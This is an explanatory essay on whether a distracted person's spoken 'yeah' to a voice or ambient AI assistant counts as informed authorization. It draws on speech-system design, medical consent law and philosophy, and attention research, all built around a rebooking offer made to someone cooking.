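# Meaningful consent from distracted people in voice-first and ambient AI

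## Spoken permission in voice-first and ambient AI

Voice-first AI is an assistant that people use mainly by speaking and listening, with no screen or one they are not looking at. Ambient AI runs in a room, car or wearable, listens or senses continuously, and may act or speak unprompted. Both now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and they ask for permission out loud before some of those tasks.

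This section uses one example throughout. A person is frying onions while a child talks to them. The assistant on the counter says the person's flight has changed and it can move them to the 7:40 for 85 euros, non-refundable. It asks, "Shall I?" and the person says "yeah".

That "yeah" is assent, meaning any outward sign of agreement, whether or not the person has understood. It is also a hurried yes, which is assent from someone whose attention is mostly on another task. It is harder to say whether it amounts to authorization, which is a person's act of permitting an agent to do a particular thing on their behalf. The software may pay the 85 euros within seconds, before anyone has settled that question.

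### From speech to action

Most speech agents in use still pass each turn through a chain of separate programs, according to *DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One program detects that someone is speaking, another transcribes the words, a language model generates a response, and a synthesizer reads it aloud. Such a system goes through five steps between a user's "yeah" and the charge to their card.

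The first is activation. Ordinarily a small detector waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" before the device passes any audio on. Here the assistant spoke first, so it can open the microphone for a reply without a wake word. For the next few seconds, anything audible in the kitchen could be taken as the answer, including the child's chatter. The system has to work out whether anyone was talking to it, and who. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), points out that even a correctly identified speaker may lack the authority to start the operation.

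Recognition then turns the sound into words. Some errors at this step matter far more than others, since a single wrong name or number can change the operation even when the rest of the transcript is correct.

Then the system must decide that the speaker has finished, a step that engineers call endpointing. The simplest method is to wait for silence. Zhang and colleagues explain that this works badly because a detector that measures only sound energy cannot distinguish the end of a turn from a pause for thought. It also cannot distinguish a real interruption from a backchannel, a short sound or word such as "mm-hm" that signals listening, not agreement. Suppose the person says "yeah", stops to move the pan, and goes on "but does my suitcase still go?" If the detector ends the turn at the pause, the system receives an unqualified yes without the question that followed.

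When the software interprets a hurried "yeah", it fills in the flight, time and price from the offer it has just read out, which it holds as a pending action. It therefore treats the reply as agreement to the whole offer, including any part the person did not hear.

The last step is the tool call. The language model writes a structured request that names a function and its arguments (change this booking, to this flight, at this fare, on this card), and other software sends it to the airline or travel agent. Until then, the user can say "no, wait" and stop the change without charge. After that, they would have to request a cancellation, and the fare is non-refundable.

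Xu and colleagues call the point at which other parts of the system start relying on a revisable interpretation the "commitment boundary". They distinguish it from the endpoint, when the speaker stops talking. A system can start preparing an action before the speaker has finished, provided it can discard the work. It can also wait until well after the speaker has stopped, while it works out who spoke or what they meant.

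### What full-duplex models change

A full-duplex model is a speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the July announcement of the model behind ChatGPT's current voice mode, describes the model as choosing many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or invoke a tool. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), by two of the company's engineers, explains that the design removes the separate turn detector from the audio path. The old detector could only estimate when someone had finished speaking, so it either cut people off or left them waiting. Without it, the five steps overlap instead of running one after another.

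DuplexSLA, the model that Zhang and colleagues built, divides the conversation into slices of 160 milliseconds. In each slice it takes in the user's audio and produces a slice of its own speech, plus up to ten tokens (fragments of text) on a separate action channel. That channel carries tool calls and labels that mark whether the user is responding, interrupting or backchannelling. The assistant can therefore make a tool call while it is in the middle of a sentence. In one of the paper's examples, the user says "play some Beatles songs" while the assistant is talking about something else. The assistant starts the music and carries on talking.

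This is faster but somewhat less accurate. On 900 test cases, DuplexSLA made the correct call 85.56% of the time with a delay of 0.648 seconds, compared with 91.33% and 2.77 seconds for a conventional chain. Xu and colleagues, who cite these figures, add that the test checks only whether the function and its arguments match the expected ones. It does not check whether anyone had authorized the call.

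A full-duplex model can process a "yeah" from the person at the stove while it is still speaking its offer, but it has a fraction of a second to distinguish encouragement to continue from an answer. After the words "your flight has changed", "yeah" probably means "go on", and Zhang and colleagues use "yes" as an example of a backchannel that should not stop the assistant's speech. After "Shall I?", the same sound is an answer. A strictly turn-based assistant misses the early "yeah" because it does not process replies while it is talking.

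The other change is that an assistant may stop talking without stopping its work. GPT-Live hands slower reasoning and tool use to a second model, which works in the background while the conversation continues. If the person says "hang on", the voice may fall silent at once while a booking request keeps running. Xu and colleagues treat stopping the speech and cancelling the action as separate decisions. They find that current tests show much more about whether a system stopped talking than about whether it correctly revised what it was doing.

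Even the record of the exchange is provisional at first. Uberti and Malkani describe how the server divides continuous audio into messages after the fact, and how the newest message's text, timing and assigned speaker can all change as more speech arrives. They are writing about transcripts and logs, but the same uncertainty about who said "yeah" applies when the word is taken as approval for a payment.

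Tool use in full-duplex speech models is recent and improving fast. Two papers from September 2026 brought it to openly available research. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) built it into the model, while *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) added it from outside and left robustness to natural pauses for future work. The same month, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported a gain of 30 percentage points over the company's previous voice model on a benchmark of pauses, interruptions and backchannels.

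### What these systems can do in late 2026

The flight example is close to a real product. In October 2026 the travel company eDreams ODIGEO announced that users of Alexa+, Amazon's current assistant, would be able to find and book flights, hotels and rental cars by voice. *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that the feature was due on Echo smart speakers within weeks. The potential audience is large, because Alexa+ is now free to every Amazon Prime member, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). Alexa+ runs on the Echo Show, which has a screen, and on the Echo Dot, a small speaker that works without one.

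Amazon's page for the assistant lists drafting messages, adding calendar events and booking services, and one of its pictures shows a man chopping vegetables in front of an Echo Show. Amazon is further along with purchases and the tasks that follow them, though mostly on screens. A related assistant, Alexa for Shopping, handles more than 100 tasks, including skipping a subscription delivery, checking on a refund and changing where a courier leaves a parcel. According to *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026), these features are in the shopping app and on the desktop website, where the customer can see what is happening.

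ChatGPT is the other obvious case, with more than 150 million people a week talking to it through features such as Voice and Dictation, by OpenAI's count in July. The company mentions hands-free help and chats on the commute among the uses. Since the summer, people can also use its desktop app to control a computer and direct other AI agents by voice. Outside developers can build on the same models. Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 to answer restaurants' phones and take reservations and food orders, and OpenAI opened a newer version to developers on 20 November for agents that carry out complex tasks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI开放GPT-Live-1.1 API* (2026).

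Whether such an agent asks before acting depends partly on its configuration. OpenAI's sample code for connecting the voice model to Codex, its coding agent, gives the agent read-only access and sets its approval policy to "never". That is reasonable for an agent that can only read, but a developer who gave it write access would need to reconsider the setting.

A voice system can record people without asking, because it already captures their speech in order to converse. ChatGPT Voice produces a final transcript of the speech it captures, and Xu and colleagues describe memory systems that keep a user's preferences between sessions. They also note that Qualcomm advertises a sensing hub and on-device processing of context in its 2026 phone chips, which would move more of this listening onto people's phones. In the kitchen, the record may also include the child's side of the conversation, although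 nobody asked the child for permission.

Buyers seem warier than sellers. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on research that found European consumers are comfortable with advice from AI, but most are not ready to let an agent control their money.

### Speech compared with a screen

A phone notification with the same offer would show the old and new flights, the date, the fee and a button. The person could leave it until the onions were done, then read the line about refunds twice.

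The spoken version takes about seven seconds, and "non-refundable" takes less than one. If the child shouts during that second, the person may miss the word without knowing it. A reader slows down at a price and skips the pleasantries, whereas a listener hears every word at roughly the same speed and cannot look ahead to see whether the important part is still to come. Listeners cannot skim back either, and they can ask for a repeat only if they suspect they missed something.

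Speech also encourages short offers, which leave out details. An offer to rebook a flight may not specify whether the 7:40 leaves in the morning or the evening, whether the fee or the new ticket is non-refundable, or whether the airline would rebook the passenger for free because it changed the flight. A web page has room for all of this, but listening to it would be tedious. The chief technology officer of eDreams ODIGEO presents the disappearance of this material as progress, saying that a single conversation will replace an evening lost across "dozens of tabs". Many of those tabs were a waste of time, but travellers also used some of them to compare prices and find the baggage rules.

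When people give permission on a screen, the page stays visible afterwards, so someone who pressed the wrong button can often see the mistake. After a spoken exchange, they can only rely on their memory of a sentence they half heard while, for example, cooking. They may also get a confirmation email, but they will open it later.

People often click through terms and conditions on a screen without understanding them, but the text stays available if they decide to look. Companies that build voice products seem to recognise this. OpenAI added visual cards to ChatGPT Voice, reasoning that some answers are more useful when people can see them. Square, which makes payment equipment, sells a restaurant kiosk that turns spoken requests into orders, and PYMNTS's *Block’s Dessa Fixes the Conversation, Not the Checkout* (2026) notes that the kiosk keeps both its touchscreen and conventional payment.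 But a kiosk customer is already standing in front of the screen, unlike the cook, who has their back to the counter.

### The argument under test

These features of spoken permission suggest an argument for caution, which has four premises.

1. Consequential actions need an informed authorization, one that a person gives with a grasp of what they are permitting and what it may cost.
2. Busy listeners often miss what is at stake.
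3. Their yes, as the system hears it, is therefore weak evidence of authorization.
4. Where waiting costs less than the likely error, the agent should wait.

By this argument, the assistant in the kitchen should not spend the 85 euros yet and should ask again when the pan is off the heat, unless the 7:40 is about to sell out. Holding a question or action until the person can attend to it is called deferral.

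The premises differ in kind, and a critic could attack any one of them alone. The first, a claim about ethics and law, exempts small matters such as setting a kitchen timer or playing a song. It leaves open what counts as "consequential" and how much a person must understand. A critic might reject it and argue that an adult who says yes has accepted the risk of not having listened.

The second is a factual claim that experiments can test, and much depends on how often it holds. People may miss background chatter while they cook but still notice a price.

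The third combines two sources of doubt. The person may have said yes without understanding the offer, or they may have fully understood it while the system got the reply wrong, because the "yeah" was meant for the child or was really a "nah". Even so, a yes from someone at the stove is weak evidence that they want the 7:40, since they are surely more likely to want it than if they had said nothing.

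The fourth rule compares the expected loss from acting on the yes with the cost of waiting. The expected loss is the chance that the yes was not an informed authorization, multiplied by the harm of acting on it anyway. If that chance were one in ten and the harm were the full 85 euros, the expected loss would be 8.50 euros, and the assistant should wait whenever waiting would cost the traveller less than that. Both inputs here are invented. An assistant that followed the rule would need real estimates of them, and would need them quickly because the traveller is cooking.

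## What makes an authorization informed

The argument for caution rests on the premise that consequential actions need informed authorization. Philosophers and judges worked out most of what that means by considering medicine and medical research, where treating someone without permission can amount to battery. The medical rulings are the most detailed attempts to settle how much a person must know for their agreement to count as authorization. They do not bind the makers of voice assistants, and changing a flight is less serious than surgery, but the same question applies.

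### The elements of consent

Writers on the subject usually list five elements. The party asking discloses the relevant facts, and the person answering understands them, has the capacity to decide, acts without coercion or manipulation, and expresses permission. In the kitchen example, the disclosure is a seven-second offer, and the cook understands only the part they took in before giving permission by saying "yeah".

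Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept the list as a summary of hospital and legal rules but reject it as a definition. A physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows well can give informed consent even if nobody explains it to her. Similarly, someone who flies with one airline every week may need no reminder that its cheap fares are non-refundable.

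They describe capacity as the ability to perform a particular task, which can vary between tasks and over time. Even so, it makes more sense to treat distraction as a threat to understanding than as a loss of capacity. Hospitals and courts use findings of incapacity to decide when somebody else should choose for a person, and someone frying onions doesn't need that. The cook is able to judge a flight change but is using that ability on something else, and the distraction may pass in ten minutes.

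### Authorizing and going along

A person can say yes without authorizing anything. Faden and Beauchamp, who think many patients merely submit to their doctors, compare this to a child who submits to a spanking by the school principal without giving permission. Someone who authorizes an action knowingly and intentionally uses a right of their own to let another party act, and takes on some responsibility for the result. A cook who says "yeah" only to make a voice assistant stop talking, with no thought of permitting a charge, has acquiesced to the charge but not authorized it.

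Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person who has substantial understanding and is substantially free of other people's control intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. The second is effective consent, which satisfies the rules an institution or legal system has set.

An authorization can be autonomous or legally effective without being both. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old thinks carefully, talks to the transplant team and decides to give a kidney to her injured twin. Her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21, so her authorization is autonomous but not legally effective, and her parents sue. The opposite can happen under a North Carolina statute they cite, which treats a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did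 not.

A voice assistant follows institutional rules. Suppose its software treats any affirmative word within eight seconds of a question as approval. The flight change will then be logged as approved by the cook, and the company will have followed its own procedure, whether or not the cook authorized the change.

Faden and Beauchamp argue that, other things being equal, the better consent rule produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them, and lets through fewer consents that are not autonomous. They do not say what share of the consents that pass must be genuine for a rule to be acceptable. They add that a rule's effects on efficiency and welfare matter too, and ask whether minimal-risk procedures need a consent rule at all. A voice assistant that asked for confirmation before playing every song would catch a few mistakes but annoy its users.

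They also confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, because it acquired its meaning there. They grant that the idea could extend to authorizing appliance repairs or hiring an agent, which is close to what the traveller is doing.

### What the asker has to say

Courts first judged how much a doctor must disclose from the doctor's point of view, then moved towards the patient's. Under the older standard, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would have disclosed in the circumstances. American lawyers associate this standard with the Kansas Supreme Court's decision in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960). British courts reached a similar position by asking whether a responsible body of medical opinion supported the doctor's silence.

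A federal appeals court in Washington rejected that approach in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a case about back surgery. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure, and feared that courts would mistake the absence of a custom for a custom of keeping quiet. They also held that doctors could not set the limits of what patients heard, because the decision belonged to the patient. Under their test, a risk is material, and the doctor must disclose it, if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding. The doctor has to volunteer this information because a patient may be too confused or overawed to ask.

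The court considered going further and requiring doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would think significant. It decided that this would force doctors to guess at patients' private concerns and leave them to be judged by what patients said mattered in hindsight.

The United Kingdom's Supreme Court partly took that further step in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had insulin-dependent diabetes, which often leads to large babies, and she faced a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about the risk, believing that women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean and that this was against their interests. The baby's shoulders stuck, and the baby suffered severe injuries from lack of oxygen.

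The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The second part of this test came from *Rogers v Whitaker*, an Australian case about a risk of blindness in one eye. The patient was already blind in the other and had asked anxiously about risks.

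Whether the flight offer discloses enough depends on the standard. Voice agents that book travel are too new to have much professional custom, so the oldest test would give little guidance, and the *Canterbury* judges' worry that silence could pass for custom applies with some force. A reasonable traveller would want to know the price, the refund rule and the details that short spoken offers tend to drop, above all whether the airline would rebook them for free. An assistant that leaves out the free option has not disclosed enough, even if the cook hears every word.

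The part of *Montgomery* about the particular person could require more of a personal assistant than of most doctors. Suppose the assistant has a record of the traveller cancelling two trips in the past year because the child was ill. That record gives the assistant's provider reason to know that "non-refundable" matters more to this traveller than to most people. A company whose product remembers users' preferences in order to sell to them can hardly claim not to know those preferences when the product asks for permission.

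Fuller disclosure need not be longer. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the court warned that a doctor does not meet the duty by "bombarding" a patient with technical information she cannot reasonably grasp, or by routinely demanding her signature. Reading fare conditions aloud for four minutes to someone cooking at a hot stove would be the spoken equivalent. The court accepted that consultations are short, but said the law should oblige hurried doctors to pause.

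The courts disagree somewhat about whether the patient must understand the information. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, a doctor meets the duty by making a reasonable effort to convey enough information, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, does not fully grasp it. *Montgomery* describes a dialogue meant to ensure that the patient understands. But both cases are about a doctor's negligence, and neither settles whether a patient who misunderstood has consented.

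### What the person has to understand

Philosophers put that problem in terms of validity. Consent is valid when it waives a right, so that an act that would have wronged the person no longer does. The standard view, as Millum and Bromwich (2021) call it in *Informed Consent*, is roughly as follows.

1. The point of asking is to let people decide according to their own interests and values.
2. They cannot do that without understanding the facts that bear on the decision.
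3. So consent is valid only if the person understands those facts.
4. Disclosure exists to produce that understanding, so the facts the asker must disclose are the same facts the person must understand.

Critics object that this asks too much, because a medical procedure can have more risks than anyone could explain in a consultation. Defenders reply, as the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* does, that the requirement covers only material risks, the ones a reasonable patient needs to know to choose between the alternatives. For the flight, the material information might be only a price and a refund rule.

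Millum and Bromwich challenge the third and fourth steps with two cases involving a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows only about A and B, through no negligence of her own, and discloses both with a warning that there may be others. In the second, she also knows about C but gives the same disclosure. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second, so the difference cannot lie in what he understood.

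Millum and Bromwich argue that a researcher who hides a relevant fact from a volunteer controls his decision. On their account, disclosure is meant to prevent that kind of control, so a person asking for consent must share what she knows, has reason to think relevant, and judges the other person would expect to hear. A supporter of the standard view could amend it to require that people understand whatever relevant facts the asker knows. Millum and Bromwich answer that this gives the right verdicts without a good reason for them. If understanding matters because it protects the volunteer's interests, how much he needs to understand should not depend on how much the researcher knows.

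Some understanding is still necessary, because without it there is no consent. In their example, a patient mishears his physician's request to draw blood as a question about highway traffic, so his "yes" gives her no permission. They conclude that a person must understand three things: that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the consent is to. The asker must also properly disclose the risks and purposes, but the person need not understand them.

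The third item is harder than it sounds, since any act can be described in many ways and people consent to what both sides took the words to cover. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) gives the example of Vincent, a patient who agrees to have a needle put into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin kind that nurses use for blood samples, but the doctor means a much larger one, which Vincent would have refused. If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the large one, even though he pictured a thin one. If he took it to mean only the thin kind, he and the doctor have failed to communicate, and he has consented to nothing.

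Millum and Bromwich raise an obvious difficulty for their own view. A man called Billy is about to join a trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window while the doctor talks, skims the form and asks nothing. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so he seems to meet all three conditions, yet enrolling him looks wrong. Millum and Bromwich agree that it may be wrong and offer two explanations. The doctor may have failed to disclose properly, for instance by using jargon. Or Billy's consent may be valid, but the doctor still has a separate duty to help him decide well, which grows with what Billy has at stake. They suggest testing people's understanding in such cases, which some hospitals do through a routine called teach-back.

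This two-part answer makes the minimal view stricter than it looks, which matters for voice AI. Millum and Bromwich say that someone who explains risks in English to a person she knows speaks only Spanish controls the information just as she would by keeping silent. They extend the point to any method the asker knows does not convey the information, when better ones are available. By the same reasoning, an assistant that reads out a refund rule while its microphones pick up a child shouting over it has not properly disclosed the rule.

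Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, thinks the minimal view is still too lenient. He argues that an asker must put the other person in a good enough position to choose, and that consent is invalid if it results from a breach of that duty. Millum and Bromwich mostly agree. But Dougherty holds that consent can also be invalid because the person was in a poor position to give it, even when the asker could not have done more to help. If so, noise that no microphone detected could invalidate the cook's permission. Millum and Bromwich can reply that the volunteer who takes the drug with undiscovered risks is also in a poor position, yet his consent seems valid.

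Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, start from claims that people have against one another, such as the claim that nobody may cut them open or read their medical records. Consent waives a specific claim and leaves the rest in force. They say consent is not, or at least not primarily, "a way of exercising individual autonomy". A waiver depends on communication, so judging one means checking whether this speaker made clear to this listener which claim was at issue. They add that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

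It is hard to say how much must be communicated. Dougherty reads Manson and O'Neill as requiring both sides to share a grasp of the act's nature, purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, which brings their view close to the standard one. Millum and Bromwich quote the same book in support of their much less demanding requirement. A defender could reply that the amount is meant to vary with the claim and the listener. That is untidy, but it suits speech, since a listener may not catch a sentence beside an extractor fan that they would understand in a quiet room.

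### The same "yeah" in three versions

Suppose that the child's shout drowns out the price, and the cook hears only "I can move you to the 7:40" and "Shall I?" On the standard view the consent is invalid, since few facts are more material than a price. The charge also fails the minimal view's test, because the 85 euros belong to the cook, and taking them crosses a boundary that changing a reservation does not. The price is therefore not just one of the further facts, and a cook who believes the change is free has not permitted the charge. Manson and O'Neill's theory gives the same result, because the cook waived no claim over the money.

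Vincent's needle helps with cases in between. If the cook assumed there would be a fee and was content with any ordinary one, the permission may cover 85 euros. If the cook had in mind the 10 euros it cost last time, the two sides were talking about different things.

The views disagree when the cook hears the price but misses "non-refundable". That word describes a loss that occurs only if plans change, so it resembles the risk of an operation more than the operation itself. On the standard view, the consent is still invalid if the refund rule would have mattered to the decision. Millum and Bromwich consider it valid, provided the assistant disclosed the rule in a way the cook could be expected to hear. Manson and O'Neill's theory could support either conclusion, depending on whose reading of it is right.

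In another version, the cook doesn't realize there was a question and says "yeah" to acknowledge "your flight has changed", or to answer the child. On all three views, the cook has authorized nothing, however complete the disclosure about refunds was. This is a reason to worry at least as much about whether people know they are being asked as about how much they know.

The agreement doesn't settle whether the assistant did anything wrong. Millum and Bromwich discuss a case from the philosophers Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, in which a man asks to borrow a lawn blower and his neighbour says yes, thinking he asked for a lawn mower. The borrower had no reason to suspect a mistake, so he may take the blower. Whether the consent was valid still matters if the result can be reversed. If he had asked to own the blower, the neighbour would have reason to ask for it back, though whether she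 was entitled to it would depend on who was to blame and how much returning it would burden him. An airline that refuses to refund a fare removes the remedy that would otherwise be due after an innocent mistake. A company whose device can detect that several people are talking has a weaker claim to innocence than the borrower.

In the last version, the cook hears everything and does not care. Every view counts this as an authorization. The standard view requires people to understand the material facts, but not to deliberate over them at length. Someone may be indifferent to 85 euros because they are rich, or because the onions are burning and they would rather pay than stop to think about the price.

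A cook who interrupts the offer with "fine, whatever, just do it" has chosen not to hear the details. The *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* judges allow patients to decline information about risks, and Dougherty defends a similar principle. If the asker has met the duty to disclose and the other person chooses not to learn what was disclosed, ignorance of at least some facts does not invalidate the consent. He compares this with ticking the box under terms and conditions of reasonable length, where people take responsibility for their ignorance. In a harder case, someone agrees to a surprise with almost no idea what it will be. Dougherty notes that even this person has some range of actions in mind, which would not include a punch. "Just do it" likewise covers an ordinary flight change but not a 900-euro ticket. This limit matters more when people give permission in advance.

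The objection that an adult who says yes has accepted the risk of not having listened is only partly right. It holds for a cook who waves the details away, but a cook who misses the price because a child is shouting has not chosen to take that risk, and may not know that a price was mentioned. The cook also didn't choose the timing, because the assistant asked while the pan was on the stove.

### Whether understanding must rise with the stakes

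It seems natural to require more understanding when more is at risk. The standard view gets this result through materiality, because more facts become material as an action becomes more serious, and the person then has more to understand. In *Canterbury v Spence*, the significance of a danger depends on how often the injury occurs and how bad it is, so even a very small chance of death may need mentioning. Judges have not turned this into a formula. *Canterbury* cites one case that required disclosure of a 1% chance of hearing loss and another that did not require disclosure of a 1.5% chance of losing an eye. Under *Montgomery*, the importance of a risk cannot be reduced to percentages, because it also depends on the patient's life, the benefits she hopes for and the alternatives.

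In Millum and Bromwich's view, the threshold for valid consent does not change with the stakes. The same three things are enough for a blood test and for brain surgery, but the asker's duty to make sure the person decides well grows with the stakes. They think this explains why many experts would let people join a low-risk study, in this case one that stores samples for later research, without understanding all of it.

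The two approaches give an agent nearly the same guidance on whether to act. Under either, it may set a timer on the strength of a mumbled "yeah" but should not move someone's savings. The approaches differ more in what the person can claim afterwards. If the consent was invalid, the person never gave up the right in question and has grounds to ask for the transaction to be undone. If the consent was valid but the agent was careless, the person did give permission but can complain about the carelessness.

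A stricter standard for informed authorization can interfere with people's right to take risks, including foolish ones. An assistant that quizzed its owner on fare rules before spending any large sum would be treating an adult like a pupil. *Montgomery* suggests a way to avoid this by placing the extra burden on the doctor, who must explain and pause, while leaving the patient free to choose a dangerous birth. Similarly, an agent that waits to ask its question until the cook can listen does not overrule the cook, unless the seat sells out in the meantime.

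Under the first premise, a person must grasp what they are permitting "and what it may cost", which covers both the amount charged and possible later losses. The amount that will leave the cook's account is part of what the cook permits, so the case for requiring the cook to grasp it, at least roughly, is strong on every view. It is disputed whether valid consent also requires grasping possible later losses, such as the fare if the trip falls through, but not that the assistant must say them audibly and, when the loss would be large, make sure the person has taken them in. It may be enough that the cook could have heard "non-refundable" when the charge is for an 85-euro change, but the assistant should find out whether the cook actually heard it when booking an 8,500-euro family holiday on the same terms.

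## What people take in by ear while doing something else

The second premise of the argument for caution is that busy listeners often miss what is at stake. This can happen in four ways. The cook may not notice that the assistant is speaking, or may notice the voice without following the words. The cook may understand the refund rule but forget it before the assistant asks the question. Or the cook may remember every detail but answer without weighing them, because the onions need attention.

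Only the last of these leaves the authorization intact on every view of consent. Most experiments on busy listeners test whether people notice what is played to them. Fewer test whether people understand and remember speech, and they reveal little about how people weigh what they hear, because the participants usually have nothing to decide.

### Following one voice among several

The engineer Colin Cherry published the classic experiments on listening to competing voices in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech, with One and with Two Ears* (1953). He played one spoken message into a person's left ear and another into the right, and asked the person to repeat one aloud as they heard it. People did this with little trouble. Afterwards they knew the other message had been speech, and they usually noticed if a woman's voice had replaced a man's. But they could not report what the speaker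 had said, and did not notice when the language changed from English to German.

Psychologists call it selective listening when a person follows one stream of sound and picks up little from the others except crude features such as pitch. A cook listening to a child's story might therefore notice that a voice assistant spoke, and even that it seemed to ask something, and answer "yeah" without having taken in a word of the offer.

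A clearly audible voice can also go unnoticed. *The unnoticed zoo* (Utz, Knauss and Carbon, 2022) describes an experiment by Dalton and Fraenkel in which people heard two conversations at once, one between two women and one between two men. Halfway through, another man walked across the scene repeating "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds. Of the people told to follow the women, 70% missed him. Only 10% of those following the men missed him, probably because his voice resembled the ones they were listening to. The flight offer lasts about seven seconds, and a synthetic adult voice does not sound much like a child, so the offer could be missed too.

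Those listeners had no reason to expect a gorilla, though, while people who own a voice assistant know that it may speak to them. Expecting a sound ought to make it easier to notice.

### Missing a sound that was audible

Inattentional deafness is the failure to notice an audible sound because one's attention is on something else. In early experiments, researchers played a single surprise tone and asked people afterwards whether they had heard it, so some who said no may have heard it and forgotten. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, removed that doubt by telling people to listen for the tone.

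Raveh and Lavie ran four versions of an experiment, with 14 to 20 people in each. Volunteers looked for an X or an N in a ring of six letters that flashed for a tenth of a second. In the easy search the other letters were small Os, and in the hard one they were similar-looking capitals such as K and W. On some trials a faint tone sounded at the same moment.

| Version | Tones heard, easy search | Tones heard, hard search | False reports of a tone, easy and hard |
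|---|---|---|---|
| Report the letter first, then the tone | 82% | 45% | 2% and 9% |
| Report the tone first, then the letter | 81% | 51% | 2% and 5% |
| Tone on half of all trials, answer required every time | 87% | 58% | 2% and 24% |
| Same again, without background noise | 94% | 86% | 3% and 9% |

Each change addressed a different objection. Participants reported the tone first, so they had no time to forget it. The tone played on half the trials and they had to answer every time, which made the listening task hard to neglect. The hard search still made them less likely to detect the tone.

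The false reports matter because people can raise or lower their score simply by being more or less willing to say they heard something. Raveh and Lavie therefore also calculated d′, a standard measure of how well a listener tells a sound from its absence:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. In the third version, d′ was 3.31 with the easy search and 1.38 with the hard one. The group doing the hard search missed more tones and reported more that were not there.

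A cook probably has a less than even chance of missing the assistant. A seven-second sentence at normal volume gives the cook many more chances to notice it than the experiment's tone, which lasted a tenth of a second and was about as loud as a whisper. Without background noise, even people doing the hard search heard 86% of the tones. The experiment is a better model of one short word inside the sentence, especially if an extractor fan is running.

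Raveh and Lavie conclude that sight and hearing share a limited capacity, so a demanding visual task leaves less for listening. *Auditory Figure-Ground Segregation Is Impaired by High Visual Load* (Molloy, Lavie and Chait, 2019) supports this with recordings of brain activity. Volunteers heard short bursts of sound in which a repeating pattern sometimes stood out from random tones. Their brains responded much less to the pattern when they were busy with a hard visual search. Following speech also involves picking a pattern out of background noise, so a cook watching a pan may find it harder to separate the assistant's voice from the sizzling.

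Other psychologists think that each sense has its own supply of attention. In some experiments, people who have just spotted one visual target tend to miss a second that follows closely, but not when the second is a sound. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, suspect that both kinds of limit exist. If so, a voice assistant still has an advantage over a screen for someone whose eyes are busy, but listening draws on some of the same attention as looking.

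Mental work may affect what the cook hears more than visual clutter does. Causse and colleagues asked 20 students to steer aircraft through a simulated air-traffic corridor while listening for an alarm tone among ordinary tones. They varied the mental work by giving the students one or two aircraft to steer, and the visual clutter by changing how many other aircraft appeared around the edge of the screen. The students missed 2% of alarms when they had nothing else to do, about 29% with one aircraft and 46% with two. The clutter made no difference to how many they missed.

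Part of the rise from 29% to 46% could reflect tiredness, because the second aircraft always arrived in the latter half of a session. But other evidence suggests that the mental effort of the task caused students to miss alarms. In an earlier version, the computer worked out the headings, and students missed only about 6% of alarms under the heavier workload. In the new version, they had to calculate the headings themselves. So someone halving a recipe in their head is probably a worse listener than someone stirring onions in an untidy kitchen.

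Experience does not remove the problem. Utz and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study by Dehais and colleagues in which 14 pilots had to land in wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. Eight of them did not notice a critical alarm, and seven of those eight continued a landing they should have abandoned.

There is only weak evidence that a lot of other sound has the same effect as a demanding visual task. Utz and colleagues report that Murphy and colleagues varied how demanding a listening task was in four experiments, and never found that people missed more unexpected sounds during the harder version. Murphy and colleagues suggest that hearing keeps some capacity in reserve as an early-warning system. A loud fan can still drown out a word, however attentive the listener is, and people who choose to follow one voice do miss others. But the results suggest that if the child's story gets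 more complicated, the cook will not necessarily miss more of what the assistant says.

### Understanding and remembering what someone said

Hearing a tone requires much less of a person than following an offer. Becic, Dell and colleagues came closer to the flight example in *Driving Impairs Talking* (2010), which used spoken stories. They studied 96 pairs of people, in which one person was the driver in a simulator and the other talked with them from inside it or over a hands-free phone. The drivers listened to unfamiliar stories averaging 12.7 seconds and retold each one, sometimes in busy city traffic and sometimes while the vehicle stood still. After leaving the simulator, they tried to recall everything they could.

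Drivers recalled 51% of the content of stories they heard while stationary and 41% of the content of those they heard while driving, about a fifth less. Their retelling was also worse in more difficult traffic, scoring 0.61 on straight roads and 0.52 at intersections.

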